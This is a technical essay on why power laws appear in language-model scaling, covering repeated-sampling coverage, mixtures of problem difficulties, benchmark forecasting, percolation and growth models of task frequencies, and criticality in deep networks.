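In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) allowed up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once. Their five benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics), MiniF2F-MATH (formal proofs), CodeContests (competitive programming) and SWE-bench Lite (repairs to real software, with at most 250 attempts per problem). Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

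For most models and benchmarks, the coverage c after k attempts roughly followed

$$-\log c \approx A\,k^{-b}$$

Once a model solves most of the problems, −log c nearly equals the failure rate, so the failure rate also falls as a power law. The formula also explains why coverage seems to grow linearly with log k. The curve is S-shaped, but its slope stays above three quarters of its maximum while coverage rises from 15% to 65%.

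Coverage assumes that something can recognize a correct solution, as a proof checker can. Without such a checker, extra attempts helped much less. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When the final answer had to come from a majority vote or a scoring model, the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The power law is puzzling because a single problem can't produce one. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. With p = 0.05, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.6% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 200.

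Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved the puzzle by looking at problems one at a time. They used the results for Pythia on 128 MATH problems and data from Hughes and colleagues on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. The jailbreaking data covered 159 harmful requests to leading models of 2024. In both datasets, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average across problems followed a power law for nearly every model.

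The reason is that p varies from problem to problem. If f(p) is its probability density, then

$$\text{average failure} = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$$

This is another average of exponentials, with p as the rate, so the condition for a power law is the same as for the loss. f(p) has to be close to C p^(b−1) near p = 0, which is a power-law tail of very hard problems. The average failure then approaches C Γ(b) k^(−b), as Schaeffer's team and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derive. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

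If p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), which gives an exponent of 1 for large k. Any continuous density with a finite positive value at zero gives the same exponent. The usual exponents, near 0.3, require a density that keeps rising as p approaches zero. A density like this is plausible because it lies between the uniform case and a density proportional to 1/p, which spreads difficulty evenly over orders of magnitude and corresponds to an exponent of zero.

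### A worked example

Suppose p follows a Beta(0.3, 1) distribution, which has density 0.3 p^(−0.7) between 0 and 1. Its mean is 0.23, but a quarter of the problems have a p below 0.01. The average failure after k attempts is

$$\frac{\Gamma(1.3)\,\Gamma(k+1)}{\Gamma(k+1.3)} \approx 0.90\,k^{-0.3}$$

The table compares this benchmark with three others. In the first, every problem has the same p of 0.23. The last two columns change the Beta distribution. One removes all problems with p below 0.01, and the other makes a tenth of the problems impossible.

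| Attempts | Failure, same p | Failure, Beta | Failure, no p below 0.01 | Failure, a tenth impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.3% | 79.2% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 44.1% | 26.2% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 4 in a trillion | 22.5% | 2.5% | 30.2% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 11.3% | 4 in ten million | 20.2% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 5.7% | practically 0 | 15.1% |

The first two benchmarks look identical after one attempt, but after 100 attempts their failure rates differ by a factor of more than 50 billion. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that halving a power-law failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. With b = 0.3, that is about ten times as many.

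Without very hard problems, the power law breaks down at around 100 attempts, when the model has had a fair chance of solving even the hardest problem. With impossible problems, the curve levels off at 10%, a floor that plays the same role as the irreducible loss. A straight line through the last column's values at 100 and 10,000 attempts would give an exponent of 0.15, half the true one.

Every real benchmark has a finite number of problems, so its curve eventually falls exponentially if the hardest problem is solvable and flattens if it isn't. A sample of 128 problems from this Beta distribution would include about eight with p below 1 in 10,000, so at 10,000 attempts the curve would depend on a handful of problems. The exponential fall or flattening would come after that.

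### Where the law fails

The jailbreaking data include a clear case of a missing tail. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the attackers' failure rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that attackers had eventually succeeded with every request, so no group of extremely resistant requests slowed the fall in the average failure rate.

Some problems are also impossible to solve, sometimes by accident. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct couldn't reach full coverage on GSM8K because the answer key was wrong for one problem. The Pythia models solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained little code. The formula also fitted some curves poorly for no obvious reason, especially on MiniF2F-MATH.

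Often nobody can tell whether a problem is impossible or merely very hard. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reports that in the published results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on CodeContests, 87 of 140 problems have no correct solution in 10,000 attempts. The curve beyond 10,000 attempts depends almost entirely on those 87 problems.

The mixture explanation is hard to dispute here, because the average curve follows mathematically from the problems' success rates if attempts are independent. It requires neither interaction between problems nor a critical point. It does not explain the tail of the distribution of success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people design benchmarks to span a range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat power law. If so, the power law depends on the choice of problems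 as much as on the model.

The exponent also depends on the model. For Pythia on MATH, it rose from 0.19 with 70 million parameters to 0.37 with 12 billion. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, predicts a similar effect from training. In his model, a linear predictor learns from examples, some of which are inherently noisier than others. The exponent for repeated attempts is the smaller of two numbers, one that grows as the predictor's error shrinks and one that depends only on the tail of the noise distribution. More training data therefore steepens the curve up to a limit, after which extra attempts become the better use of computing power. Levi confirmed the pattern in simulations and saw similar behaviour in two small experiments with real data.

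The Pythia exponents are weaker support for this theory than they seem. When coverage is very low, doubling the attempts roughly doubles coverage, and the local exponent is then 1/(−log c) whatever the tail looks like. That is 0.17 at a coverage of 0.27% and 0.33 at 5%. A better model starts from higher coverage and so shows a larger exponent over the same range of k. Brown and colleagues noticed that the coverage curves of models in one family have nearly the same shape and differ mainly by a sideways shift on a logarithmic axis. If the curve isn't an exact power law, such a shift would raise the fitted exponent even if the tail's exponent stayed the same.

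### Forecasting from a few attempts

If the curve comes from the distribution of p, forecasters can estimate that distribution instead of extending a line. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the success rates and calculated the curve from it. Problems with no successes still affected the fit, because it had to assign the right share of problems to success rates too low to measure. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit or, equivalently, needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy.

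It predicted coverage itself less well. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that it consistently underestimated coverage at large k because it gave too much weight to very hard problems. Straight-line fits were worse and sometimes predicted coverage above 100%. Kazdan's team fitted a Beta distribution directly to the numbers of successes and failures, and made most of the attempts on the problems with the fewest successes so far. Their forecasts were the most accurate in tests on MATH, CodeContests and jailbreaking.

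These forecasts still assume a shape for the part of the distribution that nobody has observed. Singh and Singh proved that results from n attempts per problem generally don't determine the failure rate for more than n attempts, even with an unlimited number of problems. For example, they constructed a finite set of success rates that gives exactly the same distribution of results over 64 attempts as a uniform distribution of success rates. Yet as the number of attempts k grows, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially for the finite set and as 1/k for the uniform distribution.

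Singh and Singh then measured how much this uncertainty matters in four sets of results published by Brown and colleagues. With 16 attempts per problem, the possible failure rates at 1,000 attempts differed by factors of 1.5 to 2,600. With 64 attempts, the range on MATH shrank to about 3%, so the uncertainty can shrink quickly in practice. The error on GSM8K had a different cause. One problem had a success rate of 0.13%, while all the others in the published data were above 20%. A smooth Beta distribution cannot fit such an outlier. By one of their two methods for estimating the true rates, it understated the remaining failure rate at least 85-fold.

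### The same argument about human practice

Psychologists had a similar debate about the power law of practice, which says that the time people take to do a task falls as a power of the amount of practice. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reported in 2000 that individual learners followed exponential curves instead. In 2001, R. B. Anderson used simulations to show that averaging curves that are not power laws can produce a power law.

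*Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting* (2011) proved that the average of many exponential curves approaches a power law when their rates follow a gamma, uniform or half-normal distribution. For gamma-distributed rates with shape b and scale θ, the average after an amount of practice t is exactly (1 + θt)^(−b), which is close to a power law once t is much larger than 1/θ.

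Later evidence favours something close to an exponential for individuals. *Refining the Law of Practice* compared candidate curves across many kinds of task and found that a delayed exponential, which starts slowly before improving exponentially, fit best in a clear majority of them. One practice session can change how useful the next one is, so the shape of an individual's learning curve has to be found by experiment. This complication doesn't arise with independent attempts by a language model, because the model doesn't change between them.

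### Predicting benchmark scores

Benchmark accuracy at a given training scale is also an average over problems, but no formula as simple as (1 − p)^k describes how performance on a single problem changes with more training. Suppose a model solves each problem once its training compute exceeds that problem's threshold. Accuracy at compute C is then the share of problems with thresholds below C. As in the quantization model, accuracy rises smoothly if the thresholds are spread out, even though performance on each problem changes abruptly.

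For a certain bell-shaped distribution of thresholds on a logarithmic scale, the logistic distribution, accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{1+(C/C_0)^{-b}}$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, in log C. It is close to a power law only at its ends. Far below C₀, accuracy rises as C^b, and far above C₀, the error rate falls as C^(−b). A mixture can therefore explain smooth scores without implying a power law across the whole range.

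*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy followed a power law in training compute when the ratio of training tokens to parameters was fixed. The logarithm of coverage follows a similar law in the number of attempts.

Most forecasts predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. The second step is often unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relationship between loss and performance in only 18 of them, or 39%. In the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

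Small changes in the setup could also change the result. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the text used to measure the loss determined which of two training sets seemed better. A common-sense quiz gave a clean curve in one study but a curve that changed direction in another, where details such as the number of answer choices were different. But some irregularity comes from the measurements. In one study, there seemed to be no trend on a reading test called BoolQ because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses.

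The training data explain part of the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a finding that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they were trained on the same data, even if their architectures differ. Loss is therefore a useful guide to ability within one data set, but the curve relating the two may not be simple. Lourie and colleagues found that some tasks scaled irregularly even when the training and validation data stayed the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that machine translation quality can get worse while the loss keeps falling.

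If models learn a mixture of skills, we would expect this kind of trouble. The average loss covers every token, while a benchmark depends on a few skills, and two models with the same average loss can have different strengths. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore trains a separate network to predict accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and from earlier scores, rather than from the average loss with a logistic curve, as is usual.

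Another obstacle is that small models often score close to zero, which leaves no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get around this by making the problems easier, either by showing the model part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence its choice of words. Accuracy then rises smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help has much the same effect as using a larger model. They fit a single sigmoid to model scale and help together, then use it to predict accuracy without help.

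A forecast using hints, based on models trained with at most 10^20 operations, came within 3 percentage points of the 25.9% GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23. An ordinary fit to the same small models missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparisons leave out cases in which every model scores above zero without hints, where ordinary forecasts have more information to use. The method also needs a worked solution or a stronger model, so it can't yet forecast success on problems that nobody has solved.

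## Where could power-law task frequencies come from?

The mixture account assumes that task frequencies have a power-law tail. If only data tuned to a critical point have such a tail, then the account still needs a critical point, in the data rather than in the network. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, proposes a model of this kind, in which tasks are clusters of related data points and the power law appears at a phase transition.

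The transition comes from percolation theory, the study of clusters that form by chance. In a simple percolation model, each site on a large grid is full with probability p and empty otherwise, independently of the rest. Full sites that touch belong to the same cluster. When p is small, all the clusters are small. Above a critical value p_c, one cluster, called the infinite cluster, spans the whole grid, however large the grid is.

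In a grid with many dimensions, paths almost never loop back on themselves, so a cluster looks like a tree. Suppose each site has z neighbours. Anyone exploring a cluster finds z − 1 new neighbours at each site, of which p(z − 1) are full on average. If this number is below 1, the exploration soon ends, and if it is above 1, it may go on forever. The threshold is therefore p_c = 1/(z − 1), where each full site leads on to one more on average. At or just below the threshold, the number of large clusters with s sites is

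$$n_s \propto s^{-5/2}\,e^{-cs}, \qquad c \propto (p_c-p)^2$$

At the threshold, c is zero, which leaves a pure power law. Its exponent is 5/2 for all grids with more than six dimensions.

### Tasks as clusters of data

Brill treats every possible input as a site in a grid with one dimension for each independent feature of the input. Different inputs can need different rules. A language model, for example, needs different rules to write a sonnet, a Python program and a chess move. Brill connects two neighbouring inputs if the same rule gives the right output for both. A cluster is a set of connected inputs that share a rule, and a network that learns the rule can generalize across the cluster. If an input has no connections, the network can only memorize it. Brill assumes that the format of the input, such as pixels or tokens, is unrelated to the structure of the world that the data describe,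 so the connections are random.

At or just below the threshold, the data form many separate clusters of very different sizes. Each cluster is a task like those in the quantization model, and its size determines how often the task comes up. Above the threshold, most of the data belong to the infinite cluster, so there is essentially one task. The loss then depends on how closely the network can approximate a single function on one connected region of the data, as in the manifold theory of scaling.

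Brill derives the task frequencies from the probability that a random site belongs to a cluster of size s or larger, which is about s^(-1/2). He treats this probability as proportional to the cluster's rank k, so size falls as k^(-2). In the quantization model, a frequency exponent of 2 gives loss exponents of 1 for model size and 1/2 for data. Brill regards these as limits for an ideal learner, so the lower exponents of real language models don't contradict them. The model-size exponent of 1 also assumes that a network's capacity is proportional to its parameter count. If capacity is proportional to the network's width instead, the predicted exponent is 0.387, fairly close to Hoffmann's 0.34.

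However, the ranking step appears to be wrong. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large, while s^(-1/2) is the share of sites in those clusters. The two are not proportional because larger clusters contain more sites. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) count clusters and find that the share of clusters of size s or larger falls as s^(-3/2). Cluster size therefore falls with rank k as k^(-2/3).

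An exponent below 1 is too small for the quantization model. At the threshold in a high-dimensional grid, about half of all full sites are in clusters of one or two sites. A network that learned every cluster of at least 100 sites would cover only about 8% of the data. The loss would not fall as a power law, because most of it would come from tiny clusters.

Brill's experiments couldn't reveal this problem. He simulated clusters at the threshold in 100 dimensions and fitted them with a form of nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a value from the closest training example. The loss matched the predictions well. But the simulation grew each cluster outward from a starting site, which selects clusters in proportion to their size because larger clusters contain more sites. Clusters selected this way do have sizes that fall as k^(-2). Natural data would match the simulation only if some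 process also selected tasks in proportion to their size before any examples were drawn from them.

### Do the data have to be at the threshold?

Nothing in Brill's model pushes p towards p_c, and he contrasts it with self-organized criticality, as in the sandpile model. He expects real data to be near the threshold because people choose data sets from which learning is feasible, and learning is both useful and efficient only near the threshold. Far below it, a data set resembles random noise, and a network can do little but memorize it. Far above it, the output depends on many features at once, and learning is extremely slow.

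This argument may explain why data aren't at either extreme, but the power law requires a much more precise value of p. In a high-dimensional grid, the power law cuts off at clusters of roughly 200 sites if p is 10% below the threshold p_c, and at roughly 20,000 sites if p is 1% below. For the power law to extend to clusters of a million sites, p must be within about 0.15% of p_c. A preference for learnable data seems unlikely to put p that close to p_c. Brill's model therefore reintroduces the need for tuning, this time in the data.

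Later work develops the model without testing whether natural data fit it. In *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill (2025) predicts that networks learn some features that identify an input's cluster and others that locate the input within it. In the model, large clusters also contain smaller clusters with the same structure. This fits the observation that larger tools for extracting features from language models tend to split broad features into narrower ones. Brill and Carlson trained networks on artificial percolation data, with p set to p_c by assumption, and recovered the data's hidden variables from the networks' activity.

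Their method of generating cluster sizes is more relevant here, because it doesn't simulate percolation. They add data points one at a time. With probability 1/3, a new point starts its own cluster. Otherwise it joins an existing cluster, with probability proportional to the cluster's size. This produces the same power law for large clusters as percolation at the threshold, although this process has no threshold. Replacing 1/3 with a different probability would still give a power law, but with a different exponent.

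### Growth in which the frequent gain more

Udny Yule used a process of this kind in the 1920s to explain why a few biological genera contain very many species. Herbert Simon applied the idea to words in 1955. In his model, each token in a text is a new word with probability q and otherwise repeats a token chosen at random from the text so far. A word that makes up 1% of the text is therefore ten times as likely to be repeated as one that makes up 0.1%.

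If a word has occurred s times in t tokens, the next token adds (1 − q)s/t to its count on average, so the count grows as t^(1−q). The k-th word to enter the text does so after about k/q tokens. Earlier words have had longer to grow, so k is also roughly the word's rank, and its count is

$$s \propto \left(\frac{t}{k/q}\right)^{1-q} \propto k^{-(1-q)}$$

If new words are rare, the exponent is just below 1, close to Zipf's law. But it can never exceed 1, and the derivation of the loss requires an exponent above 1. Hutter's learner would meet a new word with probability q at each step, however long the text. With q = 1/3, the value that matches percolation, it would keep failing on a third of the examples.

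The exponent rises above 1 if new items become rarer as the text grows. In the Pitman–Yor process, the chance of a new item depends on how many distinct items have already appeared and on a parameter d between 0 and 1, called the discount. The number of distinct items grows as t^d, where t is the number of tokens so far. An item that first appears at token t ends up with a share of roughly 1/t, so the share of the item at rank k falls as k^(-1/d). *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) bases a theory of scaling laws on this process, using it to model how often text draws on different pieces of knowledge. Matching Hoffmann's parameter exponent would require a discount of about 0.75.

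### Growth that stops at a random time

Frequent items can also gain more without competing for a place in the same text. Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, derive a power law from exponential growth that stops at a random time. Suppose an item starts at size 1 and grows as e^(μt). In each short interval it has the same chance of stopping, at a rate ν, so the probability that it is still growing at time t is e^(-νt). Its final size X exceeds x if it grows for longer than (ln x)/μ, and therefore

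$$P(X>x) = e^{-\nu(\ln x)/\mu} = x^{-\nu/\mu}$$

The rank of an item of size x is proportional to this probability, so size falls with rank as k^(-μ/ν). If items double in size every year and half of those still growing stop each year, half as many items reach twice the size, which is Zipf's law. Faster growth or less frequent stopping increases the exponent μ/ν.

This is itself a mixture, with the time spent growing as the latent variable. In this simple version, items of the same age all have the same size, and the power law comes from averaging over ages. The growth doesn't have to stop for this to work. If the number of towns rises exponentially, most towns are young, and their ages at any given time have the same distribution that random stopping would produce.

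Real growth is irregular, so Reed and Hughes also examined four versions in which growth is random. In one, which covers Yule's genera, species split and die out at random. The number of species in a genus has a power-law tail whenever splitting is more frequent than extinction. If the two rates are exactly equal, the process is at its critical point, and the tail falls faster than any power law. Percolation, by contrast, produces a power law only at its critical point.

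Reed and Hughes wanted an explanation of power laws as general as the central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many small effects follow a bell curve. They found nearly straight lines on logarithmic plots for the populations of American towns, incomes, web file sizes, surnames and the number of species in plant genera. This range of examples makes it less surprising that task frequencies might have a power-law tail. However, straight plots are weak evidence, as Clauset's tests showed, and other mechanisms would also produce them.

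| Mechanism | Exponent of size against rank | Does the power law need one special setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Percolation in high dimensions | 2/3 | Yes, p = p_c |
| Simon's model | 1 − q | No |
| Pitman–Yor process | 1/d | No |
| Stopped exponential growth | μ/ν | No |

A power-law tail therefore doesn't require a critical point. Growth in which frequent items gain more can produce an exponent above 1 only if existing items also grow faster than the number of items. This is plausible for knowledge in text, because people write about familiar subjects far more often than they introduce new ones. But none of these works measures the growth rates of real skills or facts, so the mechanisms allow exponents such as 1.1 or 1.34 but don't predict them.

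Power-law task frequencies might not be enough to produce a power-law loss. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) constructs a regression problem in which the data follow an exact power law but the loss, apart from noise added by the optimizer, falls faster than any power law. This happens because the target hardly depends on the directions that take longest to learn.

### Long-range correlations from grammar

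Language contains another power law that looks like a sign of criticality. In *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, Lin and Tegmark (2016) measured the mutual information between characters, the number of bits that one character reveals about another. In English and French text, it fell roughly as a power of the distance between the characters, as it did for notes in a piece by Bach and bases in human DNA. The curves resembled that of a simple magnet at its critical temperature. The evidence is uneven, because the Bach sample has only 5,727 notes. Poems also seem to account for most of the long-range information in the French text, as formatting code does in the Wikipedia text.

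Markov models of text can't reproduce this slow decay. In a Markov chain, each symbol depends only on the one before it, so mutual information falls exponentially with distance, losing a fixed fraction at every step, at least over long distances. Lin and Tegmark proved that the same is true of models with hidden states, as long as those states form a Markov chain.

A hierarchical grammar does better. Start with one symbol, replace it with two new ones whose probabilities depend on it, and do the same to each new symbol. After ten rounds the text has 1,024 symbols. Two symbols a distance τ apart typically have a common ancestor about log₂ τ rounds back, so the path between them through the tree has only about 2 log₂ τ steps. If each step keeps a fraction f of the mutual information, the amount left is

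$$I(\tau) \propto f^{\,2\log_2\tau} = \tau^{-2\log_2(1/f)}$$

With f = 0.8, two symbols 1,000 places apart keep about 1% of the information, because the path between them has about 20 steps. In a Markov chain with the same loss per step, they would keep about 10^(-97) of it. Changing f to 0.7 makes the power law steeper, but it still holds, so it doesn't require tuning the grammar.

Lin and Tegmark call this critical behaviour, but they use the term for any correlations that fall as a power of distance. Their grammar isn't at a boundary between two phases. They also note that some context-free grammars, the class theirs belongs to, are equivalent to Markov models and lack the power law.

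The grammar doesn't explain the tail of the task frequencies either. Lin and Tegmark distinguish their power law from Zipf's law, which doesn't depend on word order. Slow decay of correlations matters more for the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues. They suspected that the slow decay comes from hierarchical structure, and Lin and Tegmark's grammar shows how such structure could produce it.

### From Zipf's law to the loss

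Dębowski asks what else must be true of text for a power law in frequencies to produce a power law in the loss. He assumes item frequencies fall as k^(-α), with α above 1, and derives the loss in three steps.

The first step is to work out how many distinct items appear in t draws. The item of rank k has probably appeared if its expected count, which is proportional to t k^(-α), is at least 1, so the number of distinct items grows as t^β, where β = 1/α. Linguists call this Heaps' law. The simplest proof assumes independent draws, but in real text a word that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon. Dębowski allows for some of this burstiness but proves a weaker limit. The relation β = 1/α also fits ordinary word counts poorly. In texts of about a million words, simple estimates give an α of about 1, which implies a β of about 1, but the estimated β is about 0.8.

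The next step leads to Hilberg's hypothesis, which says that the total entropy of t tokens is

$$H(t) \approx ht + C\,t^{\beta}$$

Here h is the irreducible loss per token, and the second term is the extra uncertainty of a reader who doesn't yet know the facts the text relies on. Dębowski uses his Santa Fe processes to derive this term from Heaps' law. He assumes that a new fact can't be worked out from earlier ones, and that the facts don't affect which items the text mentions. He describes this as an idealization. He also offers a more mundane interpretation, in which the unpredictable facts are the spellings of new words. Since word forms are largely arbitrary, vocabulary alone might produce Hilberg's law, without any deeper knowledge of the world.

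The last step assumes that the information a network can store is at most proportional to its number of parameters. If the extra entropy also grows steadily enough, the reducible loss can fall no faster than D^(-(1−β)) with data or N^(-(1−β)/β) with parameters. This bound applies to the hardest stretch of new text, which may be harder than the average test text. Dębowski treats compute as another limit on information, which he acknowledges is harder to justify. A long computation can extract more from the same data without adding information.

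Cagnetta and colleagues describe Dębowski's construction as a toy model, which is fair for the step that attaches an independent fact to each item. The last step is much more general because it needs only a form of Hilberg's hypothesis, not a list of items. The measurements by Cagnetta and colleagues allow a rough check of this step. If the extra entropy grows as t^β, the benefit of longer context shrinks with an exponent of 1 − β, which is their γ. Dębowski's upper limit on the data exponent is then about 0.33 for TinyStories and 0.27 for WikiText. The measured exponents were roughly 45% to 60% of these limits, so the limits held but were too loose to predict the exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues got closer by also measuring how quickly correlations weaken with distance, which Dębowski's last step doesn't require.

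## Are deep networks themselves near a critical point?

The network might be at a critical point even if the data need not be. Researchers have claimed this for networks before, during and after training, and some of the evidence is good. But a critical point in the network can explain the loss curve only if it affects the loss exponent. If it does, moving the network away from that point should change the exponent or destroy the power law.

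### Random weights

The case for criticality is strongest for the random weights that a network has before training. Suppose each layer has n neurons, and the designer draws every weight at random with mean zero and variance σ²/n. Each neuron applies a fixed function φ to its input and passes the result on. The input to a neuron in the next layer is a weighted sum of n such results. For large n these inputs follow a bell curve with mean zero, so only their variance q matters. Adding up the n terms gives

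$$q_{\ell+1} = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(\sqrt{q_\ell}\,x)^2\big]$$

where ℓ counts the layers and x is a standard normal variable. If neurons also have a random constant in their input, called a bias, its variance is added on the right.

A common choice of φ is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which hardly changes small numbers but squeezes large ones to between −1 and 1. For weak signals and no bias, the formula becomes q_{ℓ+1} ≈ σ²(q_ℓ − 2q_ℓ²). If σ² is 0.9, the variance shrinks by at least 10% per layer, and less than 0.003% of it is left after 100 layers. If σ² is 1.1, a weak signal grows until the squeezing holds its variance at about 0.05, whatever its original strength. At σ² = 1, the variance falls only as 1/(2ℓ), a power law in depth.

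Small differences between two inputs behave in a similar way. In each layer, the weights multiply the difference by random numbers and φ multiplies it by its slope, so the squared difference changes on average by a factor of

$$\chi = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi'(\sqrt{q}\,x)^2\big]$$

After L layers the factor is χ^L. A deep network therefore gives nearly the same output for every input if χ is below 1, and unrelated outputs for almost identical inputs if χ is above 1. The boundary at χ = 1 is called the edge of chaos. Training depends on the same factor, because the gradients used to update early layers pass backwards through the same weights and slopes. The gradients vanish if χ is below 1 and explode if it is above 1.

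The calculation is easier for ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Half of the inputs are negative, which halves both averages, so each layer multiplies both the signal and the differences by σ²/2. The boundary is therefore at σ² = 2, which is why designers commonly give each weight a variance of 2/n. With a variance of 1/n, a signal's variance would fall to a billionth after 30 layers, and with 3/n it would grow about 190,000-fold.

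Poole and colleagues developed this theory of signals and differences in 2016, and Schoenholz and colleagues used it in 2017 to explain why some very deep networks can't be trained. The theory describes a real boundary between two phases, and designers deliberately set weights to put networks on it. Deeper networks need more precise settings. If χ is 1% too high, squared differences grow by 10% over 10 layers but by 170% over 100. Modern networks tolerate larger errors because they have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged, and normalization steps, which rescale it.

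But the power law at this boundary relates signal strength to depth, while the loss law relates prediction error to parameters, data or compute. A badly initialized network may not learn at all, so a scaling curve often requires good initialization, but that doesn't make initialization the source of the exponent. Hutter's memorizing learner has no layers, and its error still follows a power law if the item frequencies do.

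### Avalanches before training

Neuroscientists look for criticality in avalanches, which are bursts of activity between periods of silence. An avalanche's duration is how long the burst lasts, and its size is the total activity during it. At a critical point, both should follow power laws, with exponents τ_D for duration and τ_S for size, and the average size should grow with duration as D^γ. The three exponents should also satisfy

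$$\gamma = \frac{\tau_D-1}{\tau_S-1}$$

This is known as the crackling-noise relation. Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, applied these tests to artificial networks, with layers in place of time. They define an avalanche as lasting until the signal first becomes weaker than the original input, and its size as the total amount by which the signal exceeded the input's strength before then.

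They fed random inputs into untrained tanh networks that were 3,000 layers deep and 25 to 1,000 neurons wide, and collected about four million avalanches for each width. Avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude, and durations over more than two. Extrapolated to infinite width, the exponents were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration. At a width of 1,000, γ was 1.53, while the relation predicts 1.59. Avalanches of different durations also had the same average shape after rescaling.

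The exponents match those of Barkhausen noise, the crackling of a magnet as groups of its atoms flip in a changing field. Ghavasieh and colleagues therefore assign these networks to the Barkhausen universality class, a group of systems that differ in detail but share the same exponents. For each width, the team searched for the σ², slightly above 1, that made the power-law plots straightest, so their straightness is weaker evidence than it looks.

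A much simpler process, the random walk, has nearly the same exponents. In a network of finite width, each layer's random weights multiply the signal by a factor slightly above or below 1, so the logarithm of the signal's strength roughly follows a random walk. For an unbiased walk, the time until it first falls below its starting point has an exponent of 3/2, and the area under its path until then has an exponent of 4/3. σ² does have to be tuned to make the walk unbiased. But these avalanches may show little more than that the signal neither grows nor shrinks systematically, which is how the boundary was defined.

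Ghavasieh and colleagues trained networks with 300 layers of 300 neurons on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The networks learned well near the settings at which the average avalanche size was most sensitive to σ². When the researchers varied the size of the biases, the σ² at which this sensitivity peaked correlated at 0.98 with the σ² at which training began to work, and at 0.99 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The edge of chaos predicted successful training less well, because networks with large biases can be exactly on it and still train badly.

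Strong inputs and biases also blur the transition, so Ghavasieh and colleagues call the networks quasi-critical rather than critical. Their results show that plain networks with hundreds of layers need careful initialization. But they measured accuracy on the training images and didn't measure how the loss on new images depends on network size or data.

They also studied three ResNets, which are image networks with skip connections. The power laws were less clear there. γ was about 2, as in directed percolation, a model of activity that either spreads from step to step or dies out. Activity changed sharply when a scale factor in the normalization step was about 1. Earlier work had found good performance for factors from about 0.1 to 1, depending on the learning rate. Good performance across a tenfold range is hard to reconcile with the idea that it requires a critical point.

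If avalanche exponents determined loss exponents, networks in different avalanche classes should scale differently. Nobody has tested this directly, but the data exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured hardly changed with architecture, which makes a strong dependence on avalanche class less likely.

### What training does

Ghavasieh and colleagues don't generally expect networks to stay near the critical point during training, because each task introduces its own scales. Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, tested whether a network could keep itself there. Their local rule strengthens some of a neuron's incoming connections if its output varies too little from one image to the next, and weakens some if it varies too much.

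They applied the rule to networks with nine hidden layers of 1,600 neurons that received MNIST images but didn't learn to classify them. Some networks started with connections so weak that signals vanished within a few layers, and others with connections so strong that signals grew from layer to layer. All of them converged to a state in which activity was about the same at the output as at the input and small differences neither grew nor shrank. This is self-organized criticality, since nobody adjusted the overall connection strength. The equal activity is partly built in, because the rule uses the input's average activity as every neuron's target, but the result for small differences follows less directly from the rule.

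When Vock and Meisel combined the rule with ordinary training, the two worked against each other. Gradient descent alone pushed the networks into the supercritical phase, where small differences grow, and gave the highest accuracy on test images. A stronger version of the rule kept the networks closer to the critical point but made them less accurate. This doesn't prove that criticality is harmful, because the rule changes weights without regard to the task and may undo what the network has learned. The same researchers had earlier found that successful modern networks tend to be close to the critical point, and that keeping networks there by another method can improve learning. But the new experiment shows that ordinary training can work well without leading to the critical point.

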